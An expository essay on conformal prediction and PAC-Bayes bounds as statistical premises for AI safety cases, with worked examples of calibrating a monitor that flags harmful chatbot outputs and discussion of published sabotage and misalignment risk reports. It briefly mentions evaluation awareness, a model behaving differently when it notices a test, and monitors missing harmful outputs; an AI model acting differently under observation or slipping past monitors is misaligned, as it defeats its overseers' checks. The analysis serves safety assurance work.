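# Distribution-free guarantees without realizability: conformal prediction, agnostic PAC-Bayes bounds and AI safety cases

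## Realizability, agnostic guarantees and safety cases

Statistical learning theory bounds how often a predictor will err on new cases, given its record on old ones. Many of its theorems assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do not need this assumption. Conformal prediction uses labelled data kept out of training, called a calibration set, to set a threshold that keeps a predictor's error rate below a chosen level. PAC-Bayes bounds limit a trained model's expected error to its training error plus a penalty, which grows with the model's distance from a prior fixed before anyone saw the data. Both methods are distribution-free, meaning that their guarantees hold whatever distribution the data come from, but they still require future data to resemble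 the data in hand.

AI developers have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A proven upper bound on a neural network's error rate could be a good premise for such an argument, but this depends mostly on whether the theorem's assumptions hold once the network is in use.

### A small class, with and without the truth in it

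A hypothesis class is the set of rules a learner picks from. For example, an email filter might give every message a suspicion score and block those that score above a cut-off. If there are 1,000 cut-offs to choose from, the class has N = 1,000 members. The learner receives n = 10,000 messages, drawn independently from one stream and correctly labelled as fraudulent or honest, and picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

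Suppose that one of the 1,000 cut-offs separates fraud from honest mail perfectly. The problem is then realizable, and the learner can always find a cut-off that makes no mistakes on the sample, though it may not be the perfect one. A cut-off with a true error rate above ε classifies n independent messages without a mistake with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of the N cut-offs has an error rate this high and still makes no mistakes is therefore at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ, the tolerated chance of failure, and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen cut-off has an error rate of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n. With δ at 5%, that is about 0.1%.

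Suppose that some fraudsters write like accountants, and that even the best cut-off gets 8% of the mail wrong. The learner can no longer count on finding a cut-off that makes no errors, but can still rely on each rule's error rate on the sample being close to its true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, caps the probability of a gap larger than t at 2e^(−2nt²) for a single rule. Summing this bound over the N rules in the class, setting the total equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), or 2.3 percentage points here. So the chosen cut-off's true error rate is at most its sample error plus 2.3 points. It is also at most 4.6 points above that of the best cut-off in the class, because the sample may understate the chosen cut-off's error by up to 2.3 points and overstate the best one's by as much. Both statements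 are agnostic guarantees, meaning that neither assumes the truth is in the class.

Ignoring constants, the realizable error shrinks like log N / n and the agnostic gap like √(log N / n). With a hundred times more data, the realizable error falls a hundredfold but the agnostic gap only tenfold. The filter would need about 21 million labelled messages to reduce its 4.6-point gap to 0.1 points. The realizable error also goes to zero, whereas an agnostic learner only approaches the best rule in the class, so if that rule is wrong 40% of the time, the learner's error approaches 40%. Of the two agnostic forms, the bound on the predictor's own error is more useful for a safety argument, because a predictor can be nearly as good as the best rule in the class and still be wrong too often.

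The size of the class, N, matters only because the learner chooses from the class after seeing the data. If a network's weights were fixed before the test, N is 1, and the same inequality bounds its error no matter how many other networks training might have produced.

### Why realizability is doubtful

Enlarging the class makes realizability more plausible but loosens the bound, which grows with ln N. Large neural networks can fit almost any rule, so some setting of the weights may always be the right one. But a network with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) settings. That makes ln N about 11 billion, so the realizable bound stays above 100% until the sample passes 11 billion examples. A bound above 100% is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. And no class of fixed rules, however large, contains the truth when two competent people would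 label the same message differently.

Realizability is even harder to satisfy for agents that act in the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it. An exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which the agent cannot fit in its own memory. In their Bayesian setting, realizability means that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability, but such an agent may not have room for even one fully correct hypothesis.

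Even if none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner that gives a hypothesis prior probability π will never fall more than log(1/π) behind it in total predictive loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened). At a prior of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9 over the learner's whole lifetime, using natural logarithms. This is also an agnostic guarantee, but it covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. The known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, all assume realizability.

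Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability works only when the learner is more expressive than its environment, and that this condition fails once the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner. Their examples are two agents running similar source code and an opponent that can predict the learner's moves. A deployed language model that deals with copies of itself, or with people who study its habits to exploit them, is in much the same position.

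Game theorists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players will actually do. When every player has such a prior and responds optimally to it, repeated play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy. It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best response to any belief about such an opponent is another strategy in the class, so the players' priors can still contain a grain of truth. If the class also includes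 tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. Leike and colleagues then build a class that contains every computable strategy together with its best responses. They use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle, and that randomise where a definite answer would be paradoxical. Demski and Garrabrant call the solution very general but object that its agents need unlimited computing power, although Leike and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the construction arbitrarily closely. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem of finding a general and natural class open.

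Agnostic guarantees are the usual response to all this, but their reach is limited. In supervised learning, where the task is to label given inputs, some natural problems are easy to learn in the realizable case but computationally intractable in the agnostic case. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, Kosoy and Pathak report that the agnostic case usually requires infeasible amounts of data (their alternative keeps a hypothesis class but lets each hypothesis describe the environment only in part). Checking a finished predictor is far easier than learning to act well. The guarantees most readily available to a safety case therefore cover classifiers, monitors and other components whose outputs can be compared with a definite right answer.

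### Sampling, exchangeability and shift

Draws are independent when knowing some of them doesn't help you predict the others. Rolls of a die are independent even if the die is loaded. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the calibration and deployment data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order of the deck is equally likely, but they are not independent, because dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would remove the warming trend.

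Conformal prediction needs exchangeability and little else. If a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs (ties aside), so it will fall at or below a threshold near their 95th percentile about 95% of the time. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which calibrates when a robot should hand over to a fallback controller before it spills a bottle, counts exchangeability among "mild distributional assumptions". The assumption is mild when the data have been shuffled, but the cases a system handles in summer may differ systematically from those used to calibrate it in spring.

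Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a guarantee is based on and the one met in deployment. A bank that tunes its fraud filter on customers in one country and launches it in another should expect some. Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a road-sign reader calibrated on clear days and used through a foggy autumn receives a different mix of pictures, but a given picture still shows the same sign. With fraud, the relation between input and label usually changes too. Once criminals learn to copy the wording of real invoices, a text that was harmless in March may be an attack in June.

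Any shift in distribution between calibration and deployment breaks exchangeability, because exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution. Exchangeability can also fail without a shift. For example, daily weather in a climate with no seasons or trend has the same distribution every day, but the days in a week are not exchangeable because rainy days come in runs.

### Claims, arguments, evidence, and one premise

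Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, long before developers applied them to AI systems. They use a standard definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". A claim states something about the system, evidence is what people have measured or proved, and the argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. In the template cyber-misuse case that Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it: the system would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the second sub-claim,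 with no argument in between. Developers who rely on a statistical guarantee can easily make the same mistake by presenting the test result as evidence without arguing that deployment will resemble the test.

Conformal and PAC-Bayes methods might supply a safety case with the premise that, *with confidence 1−δ, the harmful-error rate in deployment is at most ε*. Suppose a team fixes a classifier, draws 10,000 cases independently from the traffic it will face in deployment, and finds no harmful errors. If the harmful-error rate were ε, the probability of finding none in n cases would be (1−ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 10,000 gives ε of about 0.03%, so the team may assert the premise with δ = 5% and ε = 0.03%.

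Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability stated inside a claim, such as a limit on the chance of a given harm, from confidence in the argument for that claim. They compare this confidence to a forecaster's track record, as distinct from the forecast. In the premise, ε is part of the claim and δ relates to confidence in it. But δ measures only one source of doubt, the chance of an unlucky sample, and excludes the possibility that deployment traffic differs from the sampled traffic.

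That omission matters more than the size of δ. In a seven-component fragment of the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent and all necessary. A single premise with δ = 5% would use up the entire allowance. Reducing the risk of an unlucky sample from 5% to 0.1% in the clean-record test takes only 2.3 times as much data, but no amount of data from the old distribution reduces doubt about whether the new one matches it.

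### What current frontier cases rest on

Barrett and colleagues distinguish inability arguments (the system cannot do the harm) from control arguments (it could, but safeguards prevent it) and trustworthiness arguments (it could, but will not). Published risk reports combine them. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6, makes four main claims about what to expect given earlier models and training incentives, the results of an alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and its limited capacity for hidden reasoning and long tasks. The report also cites monitoring and security controls, and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had reached much the same conclusion the previous autumn in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

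The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more elaborate structure, with eight claims about misalignment. It breaks expected harm into terms and those terms into probabilities, to which a numerical bound could apply. The claims themselves, however, are graded in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, it causes a distribution shift, and the test results are no longer exchangeable with its later behavior.

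Outside reviewers have also relied on judgement and experience. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the February verdict on sabotage but called several sub-claims weak without further analysis. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was inferring a low rate from uneventful exposure, as in the premise above, but without stating an ε or δ. In a separate review, METR found that the February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August misalignment case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

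The wider literature allows for statistical premises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists types of evidence that include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failure), benchmark comparisons, field logs, drift reports and analysis that demonstrates safety properties. A conformal or PAC-Bayes bound would fit under the last of these. Yet a search of research papers from June 2025 onwards found no conformal guarantees in frontier safety cases, and a search for PAC-Bayes bounds in safety cases also found none. None of the main claims in Anthropic's two misalignment arguments is a conformal guarantee or a PAC-Bayes bound. The search did not cover risk reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it shows only that none were found, chiefly in Anthropic's documents. The closest example is a proposed safety case that is based on debate between AI systems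 and relies on further training during deployment to correct errors.

For neural networks, PAC-Bayes bounds are significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test set, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025). Even with tighter bounds, the frontier cases would lack the labelled data needed for calibration. A filter's mistakes can be counted on labelled mail, but the February and August arguments concern sabotage by models that, as far as anyone has seen, have not attempted it on a catastrophic scale, so there is no labelled sample of such attempts.

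## The case for conformal calibration of safety thresholds

Nobody has a labelled sample of catastrophic sabotage, but many less serious failures are common enough to collect. A warehouse can log every part its robot drops, and a chatbot company can keep the outputs its reviewers judged harmful. Conformal prediction can use such records to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however badly the network behind the alarm performs.

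Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, argue that engineers cannot guarantee the safety of large neural networks from first principles and need data instead. They treat the network as a black box that ranks situations from safe to dangerous, and use labelled failures to decide where on that ranking an alarm should sound. A poor ranking causes more false alarms, but the share of dangers missed stays within the chosen limit. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, call staying within the limit validity and treat the rate of false alarms as a matter of efficiency, which depends on the data and on how well the ranking suits them.

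The approach has spread from robots to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists recent uses, including limiting the risk of toxic text, improving factual accuracy and deciding when a weak automated judge should hand a case to a stronger one. Lars Lindemann of ETH Zurich gave a talk on the approach, *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an online series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

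### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and a calibration set of n cases. The user first chooses a score function s(x, y), which is larger when the label y is a worse match for the network's output on the input x. If the network predicts a quantity, the score can be the size of its error. If it classifies, the score can be the negative of the probability it gives to the label.

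The user then computes the score of every calibration case with its true label, sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one with rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, q̂. Here α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the method returns a prediction set containing every label whose score is at most q̂. If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small to set a threshold, and the prediction set has to contain every label.

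For example, suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance and α is 10%. With 19 calibration cases, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 4 metres, the prediction set for a new stop runs from 4 metres below the predicted distance to 4 metres above it.

The prediction set contains the true distance exactly when the new case's score, computed with that distance, is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, which means that it is among the 18 smallest of all 20 scores. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the set contains the true distance with probability 18/20, or 90%.

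In general, this probability is k/(n+1). It is at least 1−α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), and it is less than 1−α+1/(n+1) because rounding up adds less than one to k. With 999 calibration cases, coverage therefore exceeds its target by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the lower bound also holds when scores can tie. The upper bound then rises by the probability that the new score equals one of the others.

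Statisticians call this probability marginal coverage because it averages over the calibration sets the user might have drawn and the inputs that might come next. Coverage can still be lower for some kinds of input than for others. Coverage that holds for each input or group is called conditional.

### Where the assumptions enter

The argument uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. It does not require realizability, because it assumes nothing about a hypothesis class or a true labelling rule. The guarantee therefore holds even if the network is the wrong kind of model or its developers trained it on the wrong data. It also holds if labels vary from one reviewer to the next, since the label is a random part of the case. A bad network gets large scores on the calibration cases, which raises q̂ and makes the prediction sets larger, but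 no less likely to contain the truth.

The user must choose the score function before looking at the calibration set. A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low. Formally, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable given the training data, which a random split of one dataset ensures. Users can easily break this condition by accident. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a user who has two trained models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The usual guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of score depended on the calibration cases but not on the new case. A team that wants to compare several monitors therefore needs separate data for the comparison.

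Full conformal prediction, the original method, avoids setting data aside. It retrains the model with the new input added to the training data, once for each possible label, which is rarely practical for a large network.

### A monitor that may miss 1% of harmful outputs

Suppose a company uses a second network, the monitor, to give every output of its chatbot a suspicion score. The company blocks any output that scores at or above a threshold, and wants to miss at most 1% of harmful outputs. Harmless outputs don't affect that rate, so the company calibrates the threshold only on harmful ones. The conformal score is the suspicion score with its sign reversed, because the dangerous cases are harmful outputs with low suspicion scores.

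*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* uses the same design for its bottle-carrying robot. The calibration set consists of actions that caused a spill, and an action's score is high if the robot's learned simulator gave it a low chance of spilling. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares failure alarms for robots whose networks turn images and instructions into movements. Several of the methods set their alarm threshold from successful episodes instead, which limits how often a success triggers a false alarm but does not limit missed failures.

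A threshold exists only if k is at most n. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, shows that this is equivalent to n ≥ (1−α)/α. With α at 1%, the company needs at least 99 labelled harmful outputs. With fewer, it can meet the target only by blocking everything. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest suspicion score among them. A new harmful output is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of scoring below all the others. With 999, k is 990 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest suspicion score, with nine calibration cases below it. A new harmful output falls below the threshold if it takes one of the lowest 10 of 1,000 ranks, which again has a probability of 1%.

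No method that uses only ranks can avoid this minimum. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system has a false-alarm rate of at least 1−(T+1)ε if it relies only on how a new case ranks among T dangerous ones and misses at most a share ε of dangers under any distribution. With 49 harmful examples and a 1% limit on missed dangers, the monitor would have to block at least half of all harmless outputs.

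### From an average to a premise

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The threshold it set using its one calibration set has a true miss rate that may be above or below 1%. Shafer and Vovk make the same point about confidence levels in general. One could safely bet at a 95% probability before seeing any data, but that may no longer be a fair bet afterwards. A safety case needs to include a claim about the threshold actually in use.

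We can find how the true miss rate varies by replacing each calibration case's suspicion score with the share of all harmful outputs that score lower. If the cases are independent and the scores vary continuously, these shares behave like 999 independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The true miss rate is the tenth-smallest of them. The r-th smallest of n such draws follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n+1−r, so with r = 10 and n = 999, the true miss rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points.

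The company would therefore rarely end up with a miss rate as high as 2%, but there is a 46% chance that its rate is above 1%. To assert the premise with confidence 1−δ, it has to choose a lower threshold. The true miss rate exceeds 1% exactly when fewer than r of the calibration cases belong to the least suspicious 1% of harmful outputs. The number of calibration cases in that 1% is binomial, with n trials and a probability of 1%, so the company can find the largest r that keeps the chance of a miss rate above 1% below δ. For 999 cases and δ = 5%, this is r = 5.

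| Harmful cases | Threshold (suspicion score) | Average miss rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest | 1.0% | 1.0 points | 37% |
| 299 | lowest | 0.33% | 0.33 points | 5% |
| 999 | tenth-lowest | 1.0% | 0.31 points | 46% |
| 999 | fifth-lowest | 0.5% | 0.22 points | 3% |

With the fifth-lowest score as its threshold, the company can state with 97% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of harmful outputs, provided that future harmful outputs come from the same distribution as the 999. It needs at least 299 harmful cases to claim this with 95% confidence, three times as many as the average guarantee requires. The lower threshold blocks more harmless outputs, but with more data the company can raise it and block fewer. With 9,999 harmful cases, it could use the 84th-lowest score, which gives an average miss rate of 0.84%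 and still keeps the chance that the miss rate exceeds 1% below 5%.

The exact distribution matters when the target is this small. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a simpler bound, under which the chance that coverage falls short of its target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). For 999 cases and δ = 5%, this bound allows a shortfall of 3.9 points, which is too large to support a limit of 1%.

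*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to calibrate language model monitors. The first keeps the expected risk below the target, and the second keeps an upper confidence bound on the risk below it. The paper recommends the second when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration data. Most uses that a safety case would cover meet both conditions.

The confidence statement also needs a stronger assumption than the statement about the average, for which it is enough that the calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the Beta distribution for independent draws from one distribution, and warn that exchangeability alone does not ensure that a calibration set is typical of what follows. Marques obtains the same Beta distribution from an assumption of intermediate strength, that the calibration cases are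 exchangeable with an unlimited sequence of future ones. The miss rate is then the long-run share of harmful outputs that get through.

Full conformal prediction offers no such guarantee for the particular dataset drawn, even when the data are independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score function for which, with probability close to α, the user draws data that produce prediction sets that almost never contain the true value. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to use split conformal prediction in a safety case.

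### Losses other than a miss

A count of misses gives every failure the same weight. Suppose the monitor reads long logs of an AI agent's work and marks suspicious passages for a person to check. Missing one of twenty harmful passages is less bad than missing all twenty, so the company may want to limit the average share of harmful passages that go unmarked. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to losses such as this share, provided the loss has a known maximum B and never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

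Let λ measure caution, so that a larger λ means more marked passages, and let R(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration cases. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which (n·R(λ) + B)/(n+1) is at most α. This is the same as adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, to the calibration set and requiring the average loss to be at most α.

The proof compares this choice with the one the company would make if it could also see the new case, which is the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n+1 cases within α. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, its expected loss under that choice would be at most α. The actual rule assumes the largest possible loss for the new case, so it never chooses a smaller λ. Raising λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α. If the cases are independent and the losses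 vary smoothly enough with λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), so the rule is not much more cautious than it has to be. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

In their risk-control paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues test this on a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels left outside the outline, and the limit was 10%. They pooled images from several public datasets, then calibrated on 1,000 and tested on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. In a second test, with 4,000 images for calibration, a network listed the objects in everyday photographs and missed 9.96% of them on average. These results agree with the theorem and show that the method keeps the average loss close to the limit. They do not show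 how it would perform in a new hospital, because shuffling the pooled images made the calibration and test sets exchangeable.

The method needs more data when the maximum loss B is larger, because no λ can satisfy the rule unless B/(n+1) is at most α. With B = 1 and α = 1%, this again means at least 99 cases. If the worst failure counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one and the limit on the average loss stays at 0.01, the minimum rises to 9,999.

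The condition that more caution never increases the loss excludes some natural goals. If the company counts false alarms as well as misses, marking more passages can increase the total loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user sets. They fix this by replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any larger one, but this is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

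More recent work relaxes the requirement that losses be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof in two, showing that monotone losses make the algorithm stable and that stability is enough to control the risk. Stability means roughly that adding one more case to the data would hardly change the loss at the chosen setting, and an algorithm can be stable even when its losses are not monotone. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the calibrated parameter to an agent's policy, where it controls which actions the agent is likely to take. The expected loss need not fall steadily as this parameter changes, so this method cannot rely on monotonicity either.

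Another option is to set separate limits on misses and false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this for robots with the Learn-then-Test procedure, which tests each candidate threshold against the hypothesis that it breaks at least one of the limits. Of the thresholds that pass, the procedure picks the one that detects the most failures early. If none passes, it returns no threshold, and a safety team would learn that its monitor is not good enough to meet both limits.

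### Warnings for drivers and robot arms

Luo and colleagues tested conformal calibration on two warning systems. The first warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. An existing network, Trajectron++, predicts how nearby road users will move, and the system turns these predictions into a distance that gives more weight to objects in the car's path. It compares this distance with the distances predicted in past situations that became dangerous, and sets the warning threshold so that it misses at most a fraction ε of those situations.

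The experiments used two sets of recorded drives: nuScenes, with 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset, with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Movements within a scene are related, so one was taken at random from each scene to make the cases exchangeable. This left 50 to 70 dangerous cases for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed within the theoretical bound at every setting tested. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

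The second system warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. It relies on a published network's estimate of the chance that the grasp will succeed. It was calibrated on half of a set of simulated grasps from the DexNet 4.0 dataset and tested on the other half. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised a false alarm on 11% of successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% of failures and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

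Luo and colleagues then mixed random noise into the grasping score, and finally replaced the score with noise altogether. The miss rate stayed within the bound throughout, but with only noise to go on, the system raised a false alarm on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. This shows that the guarantee does not depend on the model, and that the guarantee alone is little evidence that a warning system is worth having. A safety case that cites a conformal miss rate should also give the false-alarm rate, because people learn to ignore an alarm that almost always sounds.

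The calibration uses only dangerous cases, so the guarantee does not depend on how common danger is. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, which made little difference. The same holds for the chatbot monitor, so its calibration set can come from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs, even though such outputs are rare in ordinary use. But the provoked outputs would still have to resemble the harmful outputs from ordinary use, which is much harder to arrange.

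The miss rate in a single split can be well above the average. In the Lyft experiment with ε at 4%, the variance of the miss rate across the 100 splits was 0.0019, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 points, larger than the target itself. Luo and colleagues nonetheless consider this variance low and take it as evidence that misses do not cluster. The Beta distribution predicts a standard deviation of 2.7 points for 50 calibration cases, and the small number of dangerous cases in each test set adds further scatter. An engineer who calibrates once on 50 cases could easily get a system that misses twice as many dangers as intended.

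Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers each dangerous situation individually, and that misses may be correlated. They argue that this is good enough for an individual driver, who will probably face at most one collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. An AI developer that runs one monitor over all its traffic is more like the fleet owner, since every user depends on the same threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set if the distribution shifts, which is practical when 50 dangerous cases are enough. Other methods reweight the old cases or adjust the threshold as errors are found.

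### What a binomial interval already provides

The clean-record test described earlier bounds a system's failure rate when it has passed all n independent trials. A binomial confidence interval does the same for any number of failures, and Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact method for computing one in 1934. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that engineers who certify control systems should use such intervals instead of conformal prediction. They criticise three papers from 2024 that used conformal prediction to bound the probability that a system enters an unsafe state. They object in particular to one in which the error levels depended on the calibration results, because the theorem requires the user to fix those levels in advance.

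When each trial simply passes or fails, the conformal score has only two values. The prediction set for the next trial is then either "pass" or "pass or fail", and the second is always right but uninformative. Coppola and Mazo work through an example with two calibration trials. The theorem can then guarantee that, for at least 81% of calibration sets, the prediction set has at least a 10% probability of being right about the next trial. If the true failure rate is 95%, both calibration trials fail in about 90% of cases, the set is "pass or fail", and the guarantee holds trivially. In the other 10% the set is "pass", which is right only 5% of the time. An engineer who sees "pass" might conclude with 81% confidence that the system fails at most 90% of the time, and would be wrong every time.

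Coppola and Mazo's example does not quite support their inference that the conformal theorem provides no valid bound on a failure rate. If the engineer had fixed the error levels beforehand, and claimed a failure rate of at most 90% only when the prediction set was "pass", the engineer would have been wrong for about 10% of calibration sets, well within the permitted 19%. An ordinary confidence bound also fails only on unlucky samples, and is wrong every time on those. But the engineer's bound would be a cruder form of the one that Clopper and Pearson's method gives directly, so Coppola and Mazo's practical advice is right for pass/fail data.

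Luo and colleagues report that about 30 dangerous cases are enough for a miss rate ε of 5%, and that the number needed grows like 1/ε for conformal prediction but like 1/ε² for standard statistical learning. The 1/ε² rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 cases to bound the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation requires only 59, provided that the system misses none of them. Most of the apparent reduction therefore comes from comparing conformal prediction with a loose inequality. The rest comes from guaranteeing the average miss rate over calibration sets rather than a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

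Conformal calibration does help when the score is graded and the team has not yet chosen a threshold. Suppose the company had fixed its monitor's threshold in advance and then found that 4 of 999 harmful outputs got through. The binomial method would let it claim, with 97% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1%. It could make the same claim after setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score of those 999 cases, so using them to choose the threshold does not weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example, choosing among 1,000 cut-offs raised the email filter's margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The monitor avoids this increase because the company fixes the rank in advance and uses the data only to find the score at that rank. If the company looks at the false alarms first and then raises the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies.

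A company with plenty of harmful examples could therefore choose its threshold any way it likes on one set and compute a binomial interval on another. The resulting premise is just as strong and easier for a reviewer to check. Conformal calibration is more useful when harmful examples are too scarce to split into two sets, or when the loss is graded, as with the outlines of polyps, and there is no simple count of failures for a binomial interval.

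Conformal calibration can also help when cases are exchangeable but not independent, because its average guarantee, unlike a binomial interval, does not assume independent trials. Luo and colleagues give the example of a system calibrated on moments from many drives and then used throughout a single one. The moments within that drive depend on one another, but each taken alone is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the average guarantee applies to each. The guarantee does not limit how many dangers the system might miss during that drive.

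## The case for PAC-Bayes bounds on trained networks

A company cannot train its monitor on the harmful outputs it keeps for calibration. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this trade-off because they bound a network's error on new cases using the same data that trained it. They also hold for any training method, however many models the developers tried. With only 30 examples, holding some back noticeably weakens the predictor, so Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, consider the bounds especially attractive for small datasets. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a larger use called "verified specialization", in which a company would adapt a language model to its own data and know, before deployment, a minimum for the model's expected accuracy on similar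 data.

### Dividing up the chance of failure

For the email filter described earlier, the team chose among 1,000 cut-offs and got a 2.3-point margin by dividing the tolerated chance of failure, δ, equally among them. The shares can also be unequal. Before looking at the data, the team can write down a prior P that gives each rule h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. It then allows rule h a chance of failure of δ·P(h).

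By Hoeffding's inequality, rule h's true error R(h) exceeds its sample error r(h) by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), without the earlier factor of 2 because only underestimates matter here. Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives each rule its own margin. The chance that any rule exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is δ. So, with probability at least 1−δ, every rule in the class satisfies

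R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The inequality holds for all the rules at once, so the learner can pick any of them. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives the version where all N rules get equal shares, so ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, and describes the result as a numerical certificate of the chosen rule's error.

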